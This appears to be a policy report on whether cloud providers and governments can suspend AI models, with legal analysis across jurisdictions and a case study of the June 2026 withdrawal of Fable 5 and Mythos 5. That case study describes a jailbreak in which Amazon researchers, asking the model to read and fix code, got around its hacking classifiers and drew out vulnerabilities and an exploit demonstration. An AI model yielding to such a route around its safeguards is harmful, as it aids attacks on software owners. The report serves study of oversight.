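A permanent break would be far more serious. OpenAI's additional commitment of $250 billion is more than 75 times the revenue at risk in those 30 days. As of June 30, 2026, Microsoft had also signed $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centers, that had not yet begun. Some of these leases are conditional, but Microsoft would still have to fill much of the space if its largest AI customer left. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion then, and a suspended customer might delay payment during the dispute.

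A dispute over a suspension could be expensive even if damages were capped at a year's fees, as in AWS's standard terms. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, so under a similar cap OpenAI could claim many billions of dollars. OpenAI would first have to show that the suspension broke the contract, and the two companies have probably negotiated their own terms on suspension and damages.

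### Rival clouds and nervous customers

Microsoft's hold over OpenAI has weakened. Their October 2025 agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). In April 2026, OpenAI's models went on sale on Amazon Bedrock a day after Microsoft's exclusive rights ended. In its latest annual report, Microsoft (2026) warned investors that partners who are also large Azure customers may change where they run their work.

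In the short term, a shortage of chips limits these threats. Bishop reported in *Amazon earnings preview* (2026) that AWS's capacity was already booked for 2026 and most of 2027. So OpenAI might be unable to replace Azure within a month, but it could choose another cloud for its next contract. If demand for AI computing fell, rivals would have room for OpenAI, and Microsoft would have fewer customers to replace it, so a suspension would cost Microsoft more.

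Suspending a developer could also make other customers wary of the provider. Nayara's sudden loss of email in 2025 made its dependence on Microsoft obvious, and a hospital or bank that lost access to a model without warning might reasonably decide never to rely on a single cloud again. Providers already market a choice of models as protection. Millward reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years. If Jassy is right, removing one model will become less disruptive, because many customers could switch to another in the same marketplace.

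### Suspending a competitor

The hyperscalers also compete with the developers they host. Google sells Gemini and Amazon sells its Nova models. Microsoft is developing its own MAI models and wants them to approach the abilities of the leading models within three to six months of those models' release. A hyperscaler that suspends another developer's model might therefore gain customers for its own, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason.

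In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the agreements required the developers to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. Some of the revenue a provider would lose by suspending such a developer is therefore money the provider itself had invested.

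The staff were concerned that such partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, and make it more expensive for a developer to change clouds. They also noted that a cloud provider might learn sensitive technical and business information about its partner. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, but a provider that knew a developer's unreleased plans and suspended it just before a launch would face difficult questions about its motives.

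A developer would probably still struggle to win an American antitrust case over a suspension. US law generally lets a company choose its customers, the main exceptions apply to monopolists, and even AWS has only 26% of the cloud market. Parler's antitrust claim against AWS did badly at its first hearing. The legal risk is greater if several providers agree to cut off the same developer, because courts are usually more suspicious of agreements between competitors than of one company's decision. That is a problem for safety because a developer that rents from several clouds can keep running unless all of them suspend it. Providers could reduce the legal risk by sharing only technical evidence and deciding separately.

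Regulators have since paid more attention to the cloud companies. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether AWS and Azure should be subject to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the FTC was questioning Microsoft's competitors about the company's cloud and AI business. Both inquiries give the cloud companies a reason to document any decision to suspend an AI developer and to hold their own models to the same standard as the developer's, though neither inquiry is about safety suspensions.

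### What could make a provider act anyway?

Microsoft's annual report also warns that misuse of its AI services could lead to "reputational harm, regulatory scrutiny, service disruptions". Of these, disruption is the easiest to compare with the cost of a suspension. Without OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud business would have earned about $54 billion in the September quarter, or $590 million a day. If an AI system brought down the rest of that business for six days, and customers refused to pay for those days, Microsoft would lose more than it would by suspending OpenAI for a month. The outage would also make it much harder for Microsoft to sell cloud services.

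Legal liability is a weaker incentive so far. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had set aside $553 million for legal claims of all kinds, about five days of OpenAI's revenue. That figure covers existing disputes and is a poor guide to what a court might award after a disaster. Plaintiffs have begun to include Microsoft in lawsuits over OpenAI's products. In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued both companies, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. A company that only rents out servers would probably be harder to sue.

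Liability can also discourage a provider from investigating its customers, because a provider that finds evidence of a customer hurting people and does nothing may be in a worse legal position than one that never investigated. Its privacy promises also give it an acceptable reason not to investigate.

Hyperscalers have good reason to stay on good terms with governments, because they sell to them, need their permission to build data centers and often want their approval for acquisitions or exports. A phone call from a minister may therefore persuade a provider to suspend a customer even if the minister has no power to order it. The danger is that the same pressure also works when the minister merely dislikes the customer.

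A provider can also press a developer privately. Microsoft could tell OpenAI that it will restrict a model unless OpenAI fixes a particular fault, and OpenAI would have strong reasons to agree. Both companies would avoid the losses from a public suspension. Cloud providers may therefore have more influence than the small number of known suspensions suggests.

### Which harms does a provider have reason to stop?

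On purely financial grounds, a provider should suspend a deployment if:

p × H × s > C

Here p is the probability that the suspension would prevent a disaster, H is the total harm the disaster would do, s is the provider's share of that harm, and C is the suspension's cost to the provider. Suppose a 30-day suspension of OpenAI had a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. The suspension would then prevent $10 billion in expected harm. With C at $3.3 billion, as estimated earlier, the suspension would pay for itself only if Microsoft expected to bear at least 33% of the harm.

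Microsoft would probably expect to bear much less than the full harm from a disaster. Most of the victims would be other people, and many might never be able to prove that Microsoft was responsible. No company can pay out more than it has, so beyond a certain point a worse disaster would cost the provider nothing extra. Deciding for the public good would mean counting all of the harm, but also the losses of everyone who used the suspended model for legitimate work.

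Providers therefore have the strongest incentive to suspend when they are among the victims, as when Storm-2139 used stolen keys or if a model attacked the cloud itself. The incentive is also fairly strong after a scandal with identifiable victims, especially if the provider's own machines were used to do the damage. It is weakest when a large developer's model might contribute to a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, because the evidence is uncertain and most of the harm would fall on others, while the provider would lose revenue immediately.

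A small customer's fees may not cover the cost of investigating it. If the extortion gang pays $3 an hour for each of its eight GPUs, the provider receives about $17,000 a month. No hyperscaler would protect the gang for that amount, but one thorough investigation could easily cost more.

Blocking one dangerous function or one abusive end user costs a provider far less than suspending a developer, so the provider needs much less evidence of harm to justify it. A law that made providers liable for harms they knowingly allowed would raise s, although it might also encourage them not to look for such harms. A law that protected providers from breach-of-contract claims when they suspend a customer in good faith would lower C.

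## Can a government order a cloud provider to suspend a model?

A cloud provider might suspend a developer if the law required it, even if it would lose billions of dollars by doing so. Governments already have several ways to stop an AI service, but many apply to the developer or require someone to have broken a law. In the hypothetical case from an earlier section, AWS sells a model on Bedrock that turns out to give competent help with biological weapons, although nobody has misused it yet. The table lists the main powers in force in early December 2026 that a government might try to use against that model.

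| Power | Who gives the order | Who must obey | Grounds | Speed | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | The exporter; in June 2026, the developer | National security or foreign policy | Immediate | Federal court, on narrow grounds |
| US emergency economic powers | The president | Everyone under US jurisdiction, including cloud providers | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Immediate | Federal court |
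| US injunctions | A court, when the government or a victim asks | The defendant, and sometimes companies that serve it | A probable breach of law and irreparable harm | Days, for a temporary order | A higher court |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The developer | Breach of the act or serious systemic risk | Probably weeks or months | EU courts |
| EU Digital Services Act, with national law | National courts and authorities | Hosting services, including cloud providers | Illegal content | Varies by country | National courts |
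| UK Civil Contingencies Act | The King on ministers' advice, or a minister | Anyone the emergency regulations name | An emergency that threatens serious damage | Probably days | Courts; Parliament must approve within seven days |
| China's generative AI rules | Internet regulators and other agencies | Whoever offers the service | Uncorrected or serious violations | After warnings, or at once in serious cases | Administrative review or a court |

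### American powers

Export controls are probably the US government's fastest way to get a model suspended, and it has already used them on a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to withdraw both models for all users. Commerce could probably send a similar order to AWS, because AWS runs Claude on Bedrock and answers requests from abroad. But export law covers only foreign access, so if AWS could sort its users by nationality, Americans could still ask the hypothetical model about biological weapons.

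It isn't settled whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Commerce treats the release of controlled software to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A Harvard Law Review essay questions whether this rule fits a hosted model, partly because Commerce has said that potential access alone is not a release. Tech Policy Press points out that export controls were built around separate transfers of an identifiable item, while anyone can query a hosted model at any time. Rozenshtein still found the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Commerce might have a stronger legal case if it formally added a model to its list of controlled items, an option the Harvard essay considers.

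Companies have limited ways to fight such an order. According to War on the Rocks, the government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act exempts the Commerce Department from the general law on court review of agency decisions, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that no statute authorized the order.

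The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to cloud providers more directly. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can forbid dealings with a foreign country, company or person. Trump used the act to sanction the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. Such sanctions bind every American company, so the government doesn't have to send Microsoft or AWS individual orders. The president could probably use the act to make AWS drop a Chinese model such as Qwen, but the act is poorly suited to cases involving an American developer with American customers. An exception called the Berman Amendment also protects "informational materials", such as books and films, and a court might decide that a chatbot's answers qualify.

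Courts can act against American companies too. To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that fairness and the public interest favor granting it. A temporary restraining order, like the one Microsoft won against Storm-2139, is faster. But both orders require a legal claim, and nobody has broken a law by selling the imaginary model.

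President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, on advanced AI didn't fill this gap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how governments halt dangerous technology, describes the order's main proposal as voluntary. Developers would give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press reports that the order also forbids officials to treat it as authority for mandatory licensing. Informal pressure can still work. Later in June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest.

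State laws mostly require incident reports. California's SB 53 makes developers of the most advanced models report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Perez points out that neither law lets the state interrupt a model after receiving a report. Another California law comes slightly closer to requiring a suspension. If a business that licenses an AI system changes it so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours of finding out.

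California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters, including cloud providers, to be able to shut down certain customers' resources. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to stop answering requests, cut off particular accounts or shut a model down after a serious incident. It doesn't cover the servers the models run on, and like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if it doesn't pass by early January. Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) that lawmakers should settle the question instead of leaving it to export law.

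### How the clouds read the Pentagon's ban on Claude

A government order may have little effect if it is vague and the cloud provider wants to keep the customer. In early 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. On February 27, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they were barring Anthropic from working with the government or defense contractors. The three largest cloud providers are all defense contractors, so the ban, taken literally, could have forced them to drop Claude.

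In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts what the military and its contractors may use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the notice covered only Claude's use as a "direct part of" military contracts (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's lawyers also read it narrowly, and the company said Claude could stay available to its customers "other than the Department of War" (CNN report carried by KQ2). Google and Amazon took the same position (*Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work*, 2026).

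The narrow reading was legally reasonable, but it suited companies that sell Claude and have invested in Anthropic. By contrast, Microsoft quickly cut off the Indian refiner Nayara after Europe sanctioned it, though it was unclear whether the sanctions applied in India. A government that wants a cloud provider to suspend an important developer would therefore need to say exactly which services must stop and for whom.

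The courts have since reached different conclusions because the Pentagon made two designations under separate statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguishes in its appeal brief. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found sufficient grounds to treat Claude's integration into military systems as a security risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to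 different threats.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. A later hearing may give a developer little protection. In April, for example, the same court refused to pause the designation, even though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). A small developer under such a designation might run out of money before it won its case.

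### The European Union can order a developer to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act fits the hypothetical model best. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request safety measures if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A developer that refuses such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

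These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2, 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The European Commission says its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions about compliance rather than a withdrawal. Before requesting a measure, the office may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls restriction, withdrawal or recall the most extreme case. Starting with discussions is sensible when paperwork is missing, but it could be too slow if a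 model were already helping someone make a weapon. The developer could challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but that doesn't normally put the decision on hold.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission no power over the cloud provider. If Alibaba ignored a request to withdraw a Qwen model, the Commission could fine Alibaba but could not use Article 93 to make AWS remove the model from Bedrock. National authorities have broader powers over finished AI systems and can act against distributors as well as developers. A marketplace might count as a distributor in some cases, but AWS could dispute this because the act distinguishes a finished system from the model inside it.

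The Digital Services Act applies to cloud providers because it treats them as hosting services. An authority issuing an order under Article 9 must explain why specific content is illegal, identify where it is, and state how the host and its customer can challenge the decision. The host must then tell the authority, without undue delay, what it has done. Article 9 only sets rules for such orders, so the authority needs another law that makes the content illegal. A model that someone retrained to produce child sexual abuse images might qualify in a country that bans such tools. The imaginary model probably would not, because no law makes it illegal to store.

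In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under this act into X over sexualized images made with Grok. It did not investigate the companies that host Grok.

### The United Kingdom has a proposal but no AI law

The United Kingdom has no binding AI statute. Its closest proposal is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring larger data centers under security regulation. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) describes government amendments that would require these data centers to manage risks and report incidents to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The bill would also let ministers direct regulated companies to act against threats to national security. But it mainly aims to protect computer systems from attack, so it would be a better basis for stopping a model that hacks networks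 than for stopping one that explains biology.

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, proposed going much further. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations that let a minister shut down data centers, or AI systems inside them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". Unlike the EU's power, this one would apply where the model runs. Such amendments seldom succeed without government support, and there is no sign that this one succeeded. The bill reached the House of Lords on June 17, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and was apparently still there in early September.

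In a catastrophe, the government could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. No government has used this power. Ministers would have to show that the emergency had begun or was about to begin, so a worrying test result for the imaginary model might not be enough.

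### China puts the duty on whoever runs the service

Chinese law regulates a service more by what it produces than by where it runs. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that discovers illegal content from its generative AI service must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service. Under newer rules for humanlike chatbots, in force since July 15, 2026, a company that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service without waiting for an order, and must keep the records.

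China's 2023 generative AI rules apply to any organization that offers the technology to the public, including through an API, so they may cover a Chinese cloud marketplace as well as the developer. China's Cybersecurity Law also lets authorities order network operators, a term broad enough to include cloud providers, to stop transmitting forbidden information. A company can ask for administrative review or sue, but it normally has to obey in the meantime.

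Chinese regulators could probably find a reason to stop the imaginary model. But the 2023 rules also ban material that undermines the political system, so regulators can use the same powers to stop a chatbot that criticizes the government.

### Do other industries have a better off-switch?

Perez compares AI with technologies that governments have been stopping for much longer. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, before investigators had established the cause. The order took effect immediately, except that planes already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA lifted it in November 2020 but required specified corrections to each plane before it flew again. Aviation law established who could ground the planes and how they could return to service, but it didn't guarantee speed. China had grounded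 the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did, and Europe one day before.

Other industries divide the power to stop dangerous activity differently. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger in a chemical plant cannot close it; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to act. Environmental regulators can issue their own order for up to 60 days if a lawsuit would be impractical. On London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898, many kinds of staff could stop a train by placing small explosive charges on the rails. The rule book required a driver who set one off and saw no further signal to assume there was danger.

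Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. South Korea's is one of the broadest. The head of any central government agency there can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but the law doesn't say which agency should take charge. Vietnam lets its authorities suspend an AI system after a serious incident.

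Perez also concludes that no instrument in force addresses the infrastructure under AI, such as servers and chips. This is true of the laws in the survey, but the survey deliberately leaves out most general law. Sanctions already bind cloud providers, and American courts have ordered other companies to help Microsoft take down criminal services. The November 2026 licensing rule for overseas data centers, issued after Perez's paper, also covers infrastructure. These powers depend on who the customer is or whether someone has broken a law. Perez's argument is stronger if narrowed to the claim that governments lack a clear power to make a cloud provider stop a model because of what the model can do.

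The paper's evidence from past incidents gives weaker support for a new power over cloud providers. Perez had two AI models classify 1,400 reported incidents and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80%. Of the other 241, the company responsible stopped the system in 76, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Automatic cutoffs stopped it in the remaining 32. The 34 includes platforms other than cloud providers, so it doesn't show how often cloud providers acted.

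In 632 of the incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that something was missing. In 506 of these, it was legal authority. That result depends heavily on the decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal problems. The two AI models also initially agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Among the most autonomous systems, 30 of 35 instead lacked the technical means to stop. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots, so an order to a cloud provider might not have helped.

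The comparison with aviation is also limited because the FAA approves each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and therefore already knows the design when something goes wrong. The June 2026 executive order rejects mandatory approval for AI models, so an American agency with only an emergency power might have to learn about a model during the emergency, mostly from its developer.

Perez proposes that the agency overseeing an AI system could order model hosts and computing providers to interrupt a specified activity by AI agents to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would give reasons, set conditions for restarting the activity, and expire soon unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. Affected companies could ask for a prompt review.

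Those safeguards matter because agencies can overreach. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this didn't violate the judge's order. An agency that lost in court could similarly rewrite its order against a model, unless the law prevented it.

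The kind of order Perez proposes would work best on a marketplace such as Bedrock, where AWS could remove the hypothetical model and leave the others running. If customers ran the model on rented GPUs, AWS usually wouldn't know which machines were running it, so the agency would have to name the customers as well as the model.

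## What happened when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June 2026?

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users, three days after releasing them. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls after Amazon's chief executive told the US government that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of the models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Most users regained access on July 1.

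### Amazon's warning

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding flaws in important software before hackers do. Fable 5 was for everyone else, and its safeguards include classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Customers could buy Fable 5 from all three hyperscalers on June 9. AWS offered it through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Gerstenhaber (2026) announced it for Google Cloud in *Claude Fable 5*, and Microsoft added it to Foundry.

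The American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. Both governments had reason to expect jailbreaks. On release day, Xander Davies, who leads red teaming at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that the team had needed only a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions. After two more days' work, the jailbreak sometimes worked on multi-step tasks in which the model used software tools. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, quotes Davies's posts but found no clear link between them and the government's decision.

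Amazon's researchers found a different jailbreak that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about it. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because hackers might use it against banks. Jassy called Bessent the same day and said other developers' models were a concern too.

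Other accounts make the warning sound less accidental. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials that night to share its researchers' report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice about security risks.

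Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model, not by monitoring customers' use of it, so the discovery isn't evidence that Bedrock's abuse monitoring works. An outside security researcher could have found the same jailbreak, but would have had more difficulty reaching a cabinet secretary about it.

The officials who received the warning already distrusted Anthropic. Besides the Pentagon dispute, they had quarreled with the company over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

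### From the order to the cut-off

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, they gave the company 90 minutes to take them down, according to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios. The source said the officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the jailbreak was narrow. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

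The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign national could use either model and warned of civil and criminal penalties.

*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records when the direct service stopped. Willison, a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 p.m., but at 9:59 p.m. the script got an error message recommending Opus 4.8 instead. This was about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order and nine hours after the first deadline call. The whole process took little more than a day from Jassy's conversation with Bessent, faster than any of the earlier suspensions of large customers.

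Anthropic complied because of formal legal power. It resisted several hours of phone calls from senior officials, including an explicit ultimatum, but complied the same evening after receiving a written order backed by penalties.

### Why did Americans lose access too?

The order covered only foreign nationals, so in principle Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. But under export law, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they are. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would have missed a Canadian engineer in Seattle and cut off an American on vacation in Toronto, whom the order did not cover.

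Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Business customers made checking harder. In the insurer example, someone would have had to establish the citizenship of every policyholder who used the claims assistant. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that the problem also affected their internal tools and AI agents, which might pass a foreign employee's request to Fable without anyone noticing.

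The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadian and British staff from doing research (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026).

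A complete shutdown was probably the only safe choice, given the threat of criminal penalties and only hours to act. Although the measure was aimed at foreigners, the shutdown also took the models away from American companies that were using them to repair their own software.

### Who switched off the models on the clouds?

Anthropic could stop the models itself on its own services and in Foundry, but it needed AWS to stop them on Bedrock. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) includes a copy of AWS's notice, in which AWS wrote that Anthropic "asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions.

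The table gives the best available times for Fable 5, in Eastern time.

| Service | Who runs Fable 5 there | When it stopped | When it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | Anthropic | 9:59 p.m. on June 12, in Willison's test | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Around 9:26 p.m. on June 12, if AWS's notice used UTC | By 2:50 a.m. on July 1 |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google | Exact time unknown | Soon after Anthropic's own services |
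| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Exact time unknown | Soon after Anthropic's own services |

It is unclear exactly when Bedrock stopped serving the models. AWS's notice is timestamped 1:26 a.m. on June 13, without a time zone, and AWS may not have blocked requests at the same time as it posted the notice. Anthropic's status notice, copied in Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is timestamped 12:50 a.m. If that time is also in UTC, Anthropic announced the suspension more than an hour before Willison lost access.

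Fable 5's return to Bedrock is better documented. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records a successful request at 3:50 p.m. Japan time on July 1, although some other ways of reaching the model still failed. For Google Cloud and Foundry, *Fable's Return and Fallout* gives only the approximate timing in the table. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft launched a fuller version of its Claude service on June 29, while the dispute over Fable continued.

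The suspension also affected products built on Fable 5. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2026) removed the model from its Copilot coding assistant on June 12. It restored the model on July 1, according to a copy of its announcement published by traeai (2026). On the coding platform GitLab, users who selected Fable got errors until they switched to another model, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026).

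The withdrawal from Bedrock is much better evidence than AWS's slow retirement procedure that a cloud provider can withdraw a leading model everywhere at short notice. But AWS was acting at Anthropic's request, so it never had to decide whether to stop a developer that wanted to continue, or whether an order addressed to Anthropic also bound AWS.

AWS's contracts would probably have let it act sooner, but there is no public sign that it restricted Fable on Bedrock after others at Amazon found the jailbreak. Amazon reported the problem and left the decision to Anthropic and the government.

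Even reporting it was a significant step, because Anthropic was preparing to go public. Amazon did so despite its large stake in the company, although Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some employees joked that Amazon had "snitched" on its partner.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government and Anthropic described the same finding very differently. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability. By this reasoning, even a small gap in Fable's safeguards was serious because the model behind them was much more capable.

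Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. The outlet couldn't establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what Amazon found. The researchers prompted Fable in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. In its earlier statement, Anthropic had described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws.

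Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model meant for simpler work. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from jailbreaking Fable for these tasks.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion after reading Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response was far out of proportion. She is an independent expert, but she received the report from Anthropic, which ran the comparison tests itself. Amazon doesn't appear to have published its own version.

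Anthropic's tests are persuasive about the software flaws described in Amazon's report, but they are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have done. A weak model and a strong model that both find an easy flaw may perform differently on a hard one. Officials could reasonably have worried that the technique would also work on better-protected software, where Fable's extra ability would matter. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the government had to judge that claim in about a day.

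The government could have handled this uncertainty better by sharing its evidence in writing and giving Anthropic a few days to test it, especially since the British institute's early results were already public. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated.

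Anthropic had also said for months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, which made it harder to argue that the danger was small. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

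### A military-intelligence rule for the whole world

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services.

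The second ground fits the order poorly. The regulation applies to a list of countries that includes China and Russia, but Lutnick required a license for every foreigner. Russian military intelligence could be interested in a hacking tool, but that does not clearly justify stopping a French hospital or a Canadian employee of Anthropic, unless the department feared that anyone might pass on what they learned.

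Lutnick also treated the model itself as the controlled technology. Mayer Brown says this would be the first such control, since earlier ones covered weights or source code. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so, as Rozenshtein points out, a control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. The government might instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use hacking tools. But Lutnick's order covered all use of the models, including requests for help with a sales report.

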